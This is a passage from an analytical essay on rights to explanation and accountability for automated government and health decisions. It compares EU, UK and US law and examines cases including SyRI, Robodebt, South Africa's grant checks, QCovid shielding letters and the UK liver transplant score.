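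The courts would not enforce such a duty strictly. They let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. They do not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can become more demanding in practice, because information about a system's reliability matters more when an official relies heavily on it.

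Huq's reply is plausible, but it is an argument about how courts should extend the Tameside case, and a judge might prefer to leave such checks to the agency. The duty would also bind only public bodies, and it would cover what the official knows without requiring her to tell the claimant. A claimant who wants to complain that an official never asked about a system's error rate would therefore have to find that out some other way.

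### Due process in the United States

Under the US Constitution, how much explanation the government must give someone depends on what it takes away from them, not on how far it automated the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before stopping someone's welfare benefits, officials must explain why and give the person a hearing. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told courts to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

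Both decisions still govern benefits cases. Lower courts have applied them to algorithms that reduced people's care, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on how much of an algorithm an agency must disclose. Under the 1976 test, the answer could vary by program. A claimant would have a strong case for seeing a scoring rule if it often made mistakes that she could spot, and a weaker one if correcting her file would prevent the same mistakes. These protections do not apply to private companies, though a separate federal law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit.

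### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant, solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected; disputed secrets go to a regulator or court | Decisions with real human involvement; limits that protect secrets or other people's data |
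| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system, which the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, from the organisation using the system | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in other laws; possibly older systems |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision, with a chance to respond and contest it | The person affected | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
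| Duty to inquire, as Huq reads it | A public official relies materially on AI | Evidence that the system is suitable and reliable | The official | Private bodies; inquiries that are merely desirable |
| US due process | The government takes away a benefit to which someone is entitled | Reasons and a hearing | The person who loses the benefit | Private companies; some hearings come only afterwards |

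The differences matter most when a person and software share a decision. Suppose software flags a claimant, and an official with real power to disagree reads her file and stops her payments. In the EU, the claimant could see her data under the GDPR but probably could not demand the logic behind the flag. She could use Article 86 of the AI Act to ask the agency what role the software played, if that right already has effect. In Britain, Article 22C would not help her, and she would have to persuade a court that the official knew too little about the software. An American welfare recipient would be entitled to reasons and a hearing whether software or a clerk had flagged her.

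## Whether explanation has made governments answerable

A right to an explanation does little for a claimant if the agency can explain its decision and carry on as before. Courts in the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa have found fault with automated systems that governments used on large numbers of people, but explanations of the software played little part in the rulings. The Dutch government lost because it refused to explain its model. The Australian government's method was unlawful even though anyone could follow it.

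### SyRI and the judges who could not see the model

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") was a Dutch government tool for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked up to 17 categories of personal data from different public bodies and compared them with a risk model. If the comparison made someone look suspicious, the authorities could file a risk report on them and keep it for two years.

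The law required the government to announce each SyRI project in its official gazette, but not to tell people that it had processed their data or flagged them, so most had no way of knowing. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, people could ask to look in the register of risk reports, but they could not find out why they were in it.

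Several civil society groups and two individuals took the government to court. They described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning, while the government said that it only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell who was right, because the government had not shown the model or its indicators even to the judges. The government withheld them on the grounds that people would change their behaviour if they knew what the model looked for. The judges accepted for the sake of argument that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

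The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to intrude on private life only if the intrusion strikes a fair balance with the public interest. The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law failed this test, partly because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and that the law therefore had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

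The government therefore lost its system because of secrecy. But the judges could not establish whether the model was any good, and they did not identify a faulty indicator or a person it had wrongly flagged. Although the government had to answer for the law, nobody had to answer for any particular risk report.

### Robodebt's simple rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, could send a fruit picker a false debt notice because it averaged her annual income over 26 fortnights. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove that anyone owed anything. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier.

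*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can understand a hand-written rule without understanding how it interacts with real data. Averaging income is harmless for someone on a steady salary, but it can harm people with irregular work, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

A Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself establish a debt. The department neither appealed against the ruling nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other people with false debts could not cite the ruling, and each successful appeal corrected one debt without stopping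 the scheme.

The government held out until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had expected the scheme to save more than A$4 billion, but it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

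Knowing about the averaging helped individuals dispute their debts, but the government had to answer for the whole scheme because of a court case it expected to lose and the inquiry that followed. The inquiry could compel officials to hand over their legal advice and testify about it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after victims argued that evidence from the inquiry showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

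The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, publish the underlying rules for independent experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. A little over two years later, the same government introduced the aged-care tool whose results assessors cannot override.

### South Africa's income checks

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without work. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checks each application against government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and against deposits in the applicant's bank account. The social security agency refused the grant if a month's deposits exceeded the income limit, currently R624.

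Suppose a woman earns R400 a month washing clothes, and her brother sends her R500 for their mother's medicine. The bank check finds R900. The agency could explain its refusal completely and truthfully, and she could see what was wrong with it. The explanation would not help her, because the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal.

Judge Leonard Twala ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025) that both checks were unreasonable and unfair. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala ruled that only regular income should count, that people must be able to apply in person, and that appeals must admit new evidence. Much of the proof came from grant applicants' sworn statements about how the checks had excluded them,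 which the government did not answer.

Nobody knows exactly how many eligible people the checks excluded. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants brought the case. They cited a 2021 estimate that out-of-date employment records led to the rejection of 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified, or about 35%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at a later hearing they put the databases' error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed. That failure rate is little reassurance that the rejections were correct, because appeals that could consider no new evidence were more likely to repeat the original mistakes.

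Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic fall in the number of successful applicants to the updated digital application process. Twala's figures show that nearly all of the fall came from people who did not apply. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million and applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the agency approved about 69% of applications in both months. Some of the people who did not apply may have had no smartphone or internet connection, but the government had also just lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so others may have assumed they no longer qualified. Better explanations of refusals would not have reached any of these people, because they had not applied.

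Twala also wanted an explanation of the policy itself. An earlier Constitutional Court ruling requires a government defending a social policy to disclose the research behind it, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The National Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available and protected public money from fraud. Twala agreed that such a large grant needed safeguards, but concluded that the government kept using inaccurate ones to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but had budgeted for 10.5 million. A refused applicant would not have learned this from a full explanation of her own bank check.

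Applicants have gained little from the ruling so far, because the government appealed and an appeal normally suspends a court's orders in South Africa. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as Twala had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). The appeal judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Three months later the judges had still not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but says it cannot finalise a permanent replacement until the court rules.

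### Canada's visa triage

Canada publishes the kind of documents that the Dutch judges never saw. Since 2020, a federal directive has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns a system one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

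*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what such openness did for people applying to visit Canada. The immigration department uses software to sort their applications by complexity. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse an application. The researchers compared the published assessment, and an outside review by Canada's National Research Council, with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They grouped the posts by topic and analysed in depth the three groups specific to visitor visas, which contained some 160 posts, about 5% of the total.

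Experts can learn from the documents that the model is a decision tree and that the reviewers recommended trying more complex methods, such as neural networks. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. It may have given up some accuracy, but nobody can tell how much without testing the alternatives.

Applicants benefited little. On Reddit they compared bank balances, family ties and previous visas to work out what had counted against them. One post said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for having too little money, although the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times to correct the official estimates, which one person had seen rise from about 210 days to more than 390. The assessment rates the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Canada had already refused the parents of a pregnant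 woman on one forum, and she was trying to decide whether to reapply for them before her baby was due.

Das and colleagues conclude that the department made its system interpretable to the people who oversee it but not to those who depend on it. The posts only partly support this. Since the software cannot refuse anyone, the puzzle about the C$1,500 concerns an officer's judgement, and publishing the entire decision tree would not solve it. The software could more plausibly have caused some of the long waits. People who understood their refusals also had less reason to post, so applicants in general are probably less confused than the forums suggest.

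The study did not examine how lawyers used the documents, though the department had consulted immigration lawyers about the system. A lawyer could learn from the assessment that an officer must have made the refusal, and so whose reasons to challenge. But she could not use it to show that the software had wrongly put her client's application in a slower queue, because the assessment gives little detail about which facts the software considers or what makes an application complex. The department has also not published many of the test results and logs the assessment mentions. The officer could not explain the sorting to her either, because the department does not tell officers the sorting rules or the results of the analysis, to prevent the software from influencing them.

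### Whether anyone uses the published records

The Canadian assessment's form is part of the problem, because only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. A department can confirm that it has a process for testing bias without saying what the tests found. The assessment did lead to an outside review, which may have improved the system before anyone applied for a visa, but the Reddit posts show no sign that the assessment helped an applicant afterwards.

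The United Kingdom has a public register of algorithmic tools. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish what a tool does, why they use it and who is responsible for it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

There is very little evidence on whether anyone has used a record to correct a mistake, which matters more than how many records exist. One of the most important British discoveries came instead from a freedom of information request. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used it to obtain the welfare department's own analysis of software that flags claims for benefit advances as possible fraud. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.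 A statement of what the software was for and who ran it would not have revealed these disparities.

A good register might still have shortened some of these disputes. If the Australian government had disclosed in a public register in 2015 that its program averaged annual income, welfare lawyers could have objected before hundreds of thousands of people received debts. The department had already heard that objection from government lawyers and gone ahead, so publication would have helped by informing people outside the department, who had reason to go to court.

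Governments could find out whether their registers work by recording how many complaints, audits and lawsuits rely on an entry, and what changed as a result. If nobody outside government relies on the entries, the most likely reasons are that people do not know about them or that the entries leave out information they need.

### Whether openness helps people cheat

The Dutch government's reason for secrecy, the best available to it, was that people can evade a fraud model if they know what it looks for. Suppose a model flags homes that use very little water, because their occupants may live somewhere else. Once this becomes known, someone who claims benefits at a false address can leave a tap running. The model then catches fewer cheats but still flags honest people who use little water.

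Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that such gaming does harm, but define it more narrowly than governments tend to, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not deserve. An Australian who uses payslips to disprove a false debt is not gaming the system, and neither is someone who changes her circumstances so that she really qualifies.

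Whether an act is gaming can depend on who does it. A South African with a hidden salary could stay under the R624 limit by asking his employer to pay him in cash. The woman whose brother sends money for medicine could also ask for cash, but she would be avoiding a refusal she did not deserve. Keeping the bank check secret would make this harder for both of them. If the agency counted only regular income, as Twala ordered, she would not need to hide her brother's money.

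Cofone and Strandburg's main point is that officials' interests may differ from those of the public they are supposed to serve, which is a principal-agent problem. Agencies may want to hide mistakes or keep spending down. An agency that says openness would help cheats may be right or may be protecting itself, and outsiders cannot tell which as long as everything stays secret. Cofone and Strandburg therefore do not want agencies to decide for themselves what to disclose.

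One proposal is to start by publishing error rates. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 200 of the 5,000 honest claimants in one district and 600 of the 5,000 in another. Publishing the two rates, 4% and 12%, would reveal a difference that needs explaining without teaching anyone how to escape detection. The agency would then have to justify the difference or disclose more about the model.

Getting these figures is harder than the proposal suggests. Like the health service with its screening model, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of the people it had not flagged. Someone independent would also have to check the results, since an agency with something to hide could bias the figures too.

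A real risk of gaming rarely justifies hiding a model from everyone. Cofone and Strandburg would vary disclosure by audience, much as EU law lets a company show trade secrets to a court or regulator instead of the customer. The Dutch government could argue against publishing its list of indicators because fraudsters would exploit it, but that did not justify withholding the list from judges. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked, and that people under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation without knowing this.

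Secrecy can also encourage dishonesty. Das and colleagues suggest that visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may misrepresent themselves to fit their guesses, which gives officers more to verify and makes later applicants wait longer. They did not measure this, but it is plausible. An applicant who reads on Reddit that owning property helps has a reason to exaggerate what she owns, even if the advice is wrong.

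## Explaining automated decisions in public health

In public health, an automated system can harm people without their knowledge, whereas a visa applicant knows when Canada has refused her. If a health agency uses software to decide who gets a scarce vaccine first, a mistake in one person's favour means a longer wait for someone else, who receives no letter and has no decision to appeal.

Public health agencies also act on whole populations, so a measure can save many lives while doing little for most of the people who follow it. Because agencies often rely on advice instead of orders, people have to find the reasons convincing. The evidence can change within weeks, so a good explanation may soon be out of date.

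When an agency asks someone to stay at home, that person needs to know which facts about them led to the advice, how certain the agency is and when it will review the advice. Everyone else needs to know who gets priority under the measure and who has to wait, which they cannot learn from explanations of individual cases. Accountability is harder to assign because several bodies usually share the work. The body that chose a threshold should justify it, and the one that holds the records should correct any errors in them. The person affected also needs a single place to complain that can take the matter up with both.

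### England's shielding letters

In early 2021 the English health service was advising people at high risk from COVID-19 to "shield", or stay at home as much as possible. It had identified these people by particular illnesses or a doctor's judgement. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, then used a model called QCovid to find more of them, according to its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*. QCovid estimated a person's risk from age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, postcode and medical history. University of Oxford researchers led its development, using the records of more than 8 million people from the first wave of the pandemic, according to NHS Digital's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) risk assessment*.

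England's Chief Medical Officer and senior clinicians set two thresholds, and people who met either one got a letter. The first was a 0.5% risk of catching the virus and dying, and the second was ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Suppose a healthy woman of 30 has a risk of 0.002%. Another woman of 30 with ten times that risk, or 0.02%, would get the same letter as a man of 75 with a risk of 0.5%, which is 25 times as high as hers.

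On 16 February 2021 the government announced that 1.7 million more people should shield and that 820,000 of them would move up the vaccine queue, as ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reported. Figures that NHS Digital published six days later, analysed by the doctors' magazine Pulse, put the actual number at just over 1.5 million, and the Office for National Statistics gives the same total. Of those added, about 275,000 were under 40, and another 683,000 were over 70 and already qualified for a vaccine because of their age.

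The letter they received, the NHS's *Important advice to keep you safe from coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2021), attributed the result to "a combination of underlying risk factors or health issues" without naming any of them. It warned that the health service had been extra cautious and that the reader's risk might be lower than estimated. It also explained that shielding was advice, not law, and linked to descriptions of the model. Readers could therefore find out which factors QCovid considered, but not which ones had led to their own result.

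Her family doctor (GP) might not know either. General Practice Content Commons' *Explainer information for patients about QCOVID* (2021), a template for surgeries to give to patients, included the words "we are unable to tell you why you have been added". This was too pessimistic, because GPs had a version of QCovid that they could run on one patient at a time, although it might give a different result because it drew on different records.

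Those records were often incomplete. If a record lacked a BMI, NHS Digital assumed 31, which counts as obese. If it lacked an ethnicity, the agency assumed the one with the highest risk. A slim white man whose record lacked both would be scored as an obese Black man. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reported that NHS Digital had used at least one such assumption for about 430,000 patients. Many of them would have been at high risk anyway, so the figure is not a count of people flagged by mistake. NHS Digital thought it "highly unlikely" that a single assumption would put someone on the list.

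Other records wrongly showed some women who had had gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy and can disappear after the birth, as having ordinary diabetes. NHS Digital later said that a woman could leave the list if she had no other significant condition, a BMI between 16 and 41 and a recent blood test that did not show diabetes. Women who left the list would still get their vaccines early.

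The Department of Health and Social Care had decided that it was better to overestimate risk than to miss someone. That is reasonable when a false alarm means six weeks at home and a missed case may mean a death. But the people who made this decision did not take the phone calls from patients asking about it. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that patients were ringing to ask, "Why am I in group six, I don't have a problem".

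Unlike the Australian aged-care assessors, GPs could act on such calls by adding a patient to the list or removing one, and they could see when NHS Digital had filled a gap in the record. A patient could therefore get a mistake corrected without an explanation of how the model worked. This would have been easier if the letter had included a sentence such as "We had no record of your weight, so we assumed a BMI of 31," because anyone with a set of scales could have checked the assumption.

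People whom the system had wrongly left out received no letter. GPs could look up patients who had fallen just short of the thresholds, but that list was incomplete because NHS Digital had not assessed everyone.

### Stanford's points system

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a university hospital group in California, used a much simpler rule than QCovid to decide which of its staff should get the first COVID-19 vaccines. Of about 5,000 doses, it allocated seven to residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). Many of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows treated COVID-19 patients, while some of the senior doctors ahead of them in line were working from home.

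The rule added up points. According to *Government Technology*, employees got points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, for meeting state health guidelines, and for features of their job, such as how common COVID-19 was in their department. Karen Hao, who reported on the rule for *MIT Technology Review*, told *Marketplace* that it was not very complex.

The rule put residents at a disadvantage, although each part of it sounds sensible. Most residents are in their late twenties or early thirties, too old for one age bonus and too young for the other. They also rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter into the calculation, according to a chief resident's email that the news organisation ProPublica obtained. A 29-year-old resident who worked nights putting COVID-19 patients on ventilators could therefore score lower than a 66-year-old colleague who saw patients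 by video.

Nobody could have worked out from the formula alone how many residents would rank among the first 5,000, because the ranking also depended on the staff's ages and working patterns. But anyone with the staff list could have sorted it by score and counted the residents in that group.

*Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (BigDATAwire, 2020) quotes a video in which a Stanford director told protesters that "our algorithm" had clearly not worked. This description is misleading, because the algorithm seems to have worked as designed. Its designers had left out something they should have considered, much as the designers of the health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer studied had chosen the wrong quantity to predict.

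Stanford nevertheless corrected its mistake faster than any government in the previous section. It apologised on the day of the protest, 18 December. Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure to the virus, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported. The residents achieved this without needing an explanation of the rule because they worked in the same buildings, could compare who had an appointment, and were hard for a hospital to ignore during a pandemic. Patients on a national waiting list have none of these advantages.

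### The liver score and younger patients

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation in the UK, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered about half of all donated livers. Each of these livers is offered to the adult on the national list who scores highest for it. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to an NHS Blood and Transplant presentation. These decisions concern individual patients, but they resemble vaccine allocation because a liver given to one patient is unavailable to others.

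The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the scheme could have had any of three goals. It could put the sickest patients first (need), or those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or those whose lives a transplant would extend the most (benefit). The scheme's designers chose benefit, and measured it as

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

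counting only the next five years, or 1,826 days.

Researchers who modelled the score for patients of the Scottish transplant unit, in a study published in 2024, found that older patients scored far higher even though standard measures rated the two age groups' liver disease as equally severe. These are the median predictions:

| Age | Days alive with a transplant | Days alive without one | Score |
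|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 1,599 | 263 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 1,573 | 861 | 706 |

(The scores differ slightly from the subtraction because each figure is a separate median.)

The five-year limit produces much of this gap. Suppose a transplant would give a typical younger patient 30 more years and a typical older one 12. Without the limit, the younger patient would gain about 10,950 − 861 = 10,089 days and the older one 4,380 − 263 = 4,117, which would reverse their order. With the limit, the formula counts almost the same survival after a transplant for both, so the ranking depends mainly on how soon each would die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had justified it on the grounds that it took benefit into account.

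There is a case for ranking patients by need, because a patient who will probably die within nine months has a stronger claim to the next liver than one who can wait two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, but the advantage has since become less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and between 6% and 12% in the years after it began. Even if ranking by need is justified, patients were told that the scheme pursued benefit, which many would understand as favouring the young.

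In 2015, three years before the scheme began, one patient group warned officials that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The designers had chosen five years because longer records were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues think the designers may not have realised how large the effect would be.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, found out by accident that the score existed. She asked the health service to explain it and was repeatedly told that she would not understand, Narayanan and colleagues recount from a *Financial Times* investigation. She then found a web calculator by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team, which let her try different values and see how heavily age counted. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could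 score high enough for priority, however ill. The Scottish modelling suggests that this exaggerates only slightly, since many younger patients needed extremely severe disease to have a realistic chance of an offer.

The score uses regression, a standard statistical method whose weights people can read, rather than an opaque model such as a neural network. Even so, experts missed a stranger fault for years. The formula predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so those with cancer were rarely offered a liver in the first three years. Attia, Rowe and colleagues used the case to argue for transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). But reading the weights would not have been enough to find the fault, because the designers had built separate models for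 patients with and without cancer, and it appeared only when someone ran the same patients through both. In a healthcare case about software for matching kidneys to patients, members of the British citizens' juries preferred accuracy to explanation. They might have hesitated if they had known how much depends on what such software predicts.

NHS Blood and Transplant corrected the formula's fault with cancer in 2022, but the formula still counted only five years of survival. In April 2025 seven patient organisations complained in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the weight of each factor was still unclear to patients. An official review then recommended big changes. In *NLOS*, a response to a draft of that review, PSC Support welcomed the proposals for an appeals process, a calculator for patients and an end to counting age without adjustment. It also noted that changes agreed earlier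 had gone unmade for more than five years. The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that work to implement it would begin.

The UK's rule for allocating donor hearts has a similar history and was even simpler. When a donor was 16 or older, adults had priority over children. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant said it would give children much higher priority, after doctors and families protested that children waited five times as long as adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

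### When an explanation would expose someone else

Meredith could experiment with a calculator because it needed only facts about her, but the exposure-notification apps that many countries introduced in 2020 relied on facts about other people. Users were asked to isolate after contact with someone who had COVID-19, and they would naturally want to know who the person was and where and when the contact happened.

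Most of these apps used a system that Apple and Google had designed to protect privacy. Phones near each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, other phones downloaded the information needed to recognise that user's codes and looked for a match. Each phone then estimated the risk from how long the contact had lasted and how strong the signal had been, without the health agency learning who had met whom.

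Telling users of a contact-tracing app when a contact took place can help them contest an alert, but it may also reveal who was infected. Suppose a man lives alone and saw only one friend last week, on Tuesday evening. If his app says that the contact took place on Tuesday at eight, he can infer his friend's diagnosis. For another user, the time could show that the alert was a false alarm. If her contact took place at three in the morning, the infected person was probably a neighbour on the other side of her bedroom wall.

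This conflict is more fundamental than one over a trade secret. A court can examine a secret formula in private, but no official holds the information behind the woman's alert. If she rings the health agency, nobody there can look up her contact or decide that the wall made it harmless. In England, a call from a contact tracer created a legal duty to isolate, but an alert from the app did not, because the app was anonymous. People could legally ignore an alert they doubted, which gave the agency more reason to convince them.

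A compromise is to give the day but not the hour, as Germany's app did. This helps a user who spent that day alone at home, and it protects the infected person unless, like the man's friend, that person was one of very few people the user met.

The agency can say much more about the system than about any single alert. It can publish what counts as a risky contact and how often alerts are right. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the people notified by the app for England and Wales in its first three months went on to develop symptoms and test positive. Without exposing anyone's diagnosis, the alert could have said that about six in every hundred people who received it became ill, and that nobody could yet tell which six. Some users would have decided that the risk was too small to justify staying at home. Others might have found the request more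 reasonable than an unexplained order.

A test can also partly replace an explanation. Once tests are cheap and quick, the woman with the infected neighbour can find out whether she has caught the virus without learning whose phone set off the alert. One negative test does not rule out a very recent infection, but she would learn more about her own risk from a few tests over the following days than from knowing the time of the contact.

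### Publishing what a rule does to groups

Health agencies have since found other uses for AI, many of which involve no decision about a named person. In 2025 the UK Health Security Agency tested whether language models could spot signs of food poisoning in online restaurant reviews, and the World Health Organization launched a new version of its system for scanning public sources for signs of outbreaks. An investigator can check a warning from such a tool by reading the sources behind it, but an outbreak the tool misses produces no warning to check. If people in one neighbourhood rarely write reviews, or write them in a language the model handles badly, an outbreak there may go unnoticed for longer, and the people who fall ill will not know that software played a part.

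The WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health covers both parts of explicability. It recommends that agencies publish enough information for public debate before they design or introduce a system, and that they tailor explanations to the people who receive them. It also recommends that people harmed by an algorithm be able to question the decision and obtain redress. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies, including those responsible for health, a year to introduce impact assessments, ongoing monitoring and human oversight for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

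Such rules could still leave the Stanford mistake undiscovered, because an agency can publish a formula, assess it and explain it to each person without counting who benefits. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large generative models comes closer to filling this gap. It recommends that independent auditors examine models in large-scale use and publish the effects separately for different kinds of user, such as by age, race or disability. The same kind of audit would make sense for a points score. In 2017, NHS Blood and Transplant could have run its formula on past waiting lists and published a table showing the share of livers each age group would receive, which patients could have understood without knowing any statistics.

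The auditors would still have to choose the right groups. A breakdown by age would have exposed the liver score's effect on younger patients but not its treatment of people with cancer. At Stanford, a breakdown by race or sex could have looked fair, because the people who lost out had a type of job in common. For QCovid, the group that mattered was people with gaps in their medical records, which is not on any standard list of characteristics to check. People who know the work or live with the illness, like the patients who objected to the five-year limit in 2015, are the most likely to suggest such groups.

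## Turning explicability into design requirements

A patient group objected to the liver score's five-year limit three years before the scheme began, but the limit stayed. Value sensitive design is a method for dealing with such objections while a system is still being designed. Designers identify the values at stake and translate them into testable requirements.

### From values to requirements

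Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing the method in the 1980s. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) describes its three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat and carry out in any order. In an empirical investigation, designers find out whom a technology affects and what those people care about. In a conceptual investigation, they work out what each value means and how it might conflict with others. In a technical investigation, they examine how a design helps or harms those values. Designers applying the method to the liver score would have asked younger patients what they expected from a fair scheme, decided whether "benefit" meant years gained over a lifetime or only within five years, and run the formula on past waiting lists.

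Friedman and colleagues proposed thirteen values for designers of information systems to consider, including privacy, autonomy, freedom from bias, courtesy and calmness. The list includes accountability and trust but not explicability. A team using only this list might put someone in charge of a system without ensuring that anyone could understand it. Researchers still use the list, for example in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what people think about the standing instructions that companies give to chatbots.

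An engineer cannot tell from a list of values what to build. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) notes that value sensitive design lacks a concrete procedure for translating values into design requirements, and that Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, supplied one in 2013 with the values hierarchy. The hierarchy has three levels. Values, at the top, are general descriptions of what is worth pursuing. Norms, in the middle, specify what respecting or promoting a value involves in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to build and measure.

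*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), from the Delft Design for Values Institute, describes one of van de Poel's examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 cm² of floor for each hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. Designers can also work back from the requirements to the value by asking what each requirement is for.

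A precise requirement can still fail to serve its value. A floor area of 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, which many people would not call enough living space. Van de Poel, in the lecture slides *Design for values*, therefore asks whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value. Researchers have paid little attention to how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only two studies on the subject.

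### What changes with AI

Unlike a hen house, which keeps its dimensions once it is built, a machine-learning system may not keep the properties its designers gave it. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that people may be unable to tell what such a system has learned, and that it may go on learning until it no longer fits the values its designers intended. They adapt the method in three ways.

They first separate values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. Designers try to achieve as much as possible of the values to promote, for which they suggest the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health. Explicability is a value to respect, along with autonomy, fairness and the prevention of harm, so requirements for it will usually be constraints that any acceptable design has to meet. On this view, a bank does not have to keep explaining its refusals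 more fully, but it can't make up for a missing explanation by making more accurate decisions.

For the middle level of the hierarchy, Umbrello and van de Poel use seven principles that Josh Cowls and colleagues drew up for AI projects with social aims. The closest to explicability is "receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes", which means that operators should fit an explanation to the person who receives it and be open about what the system is for.

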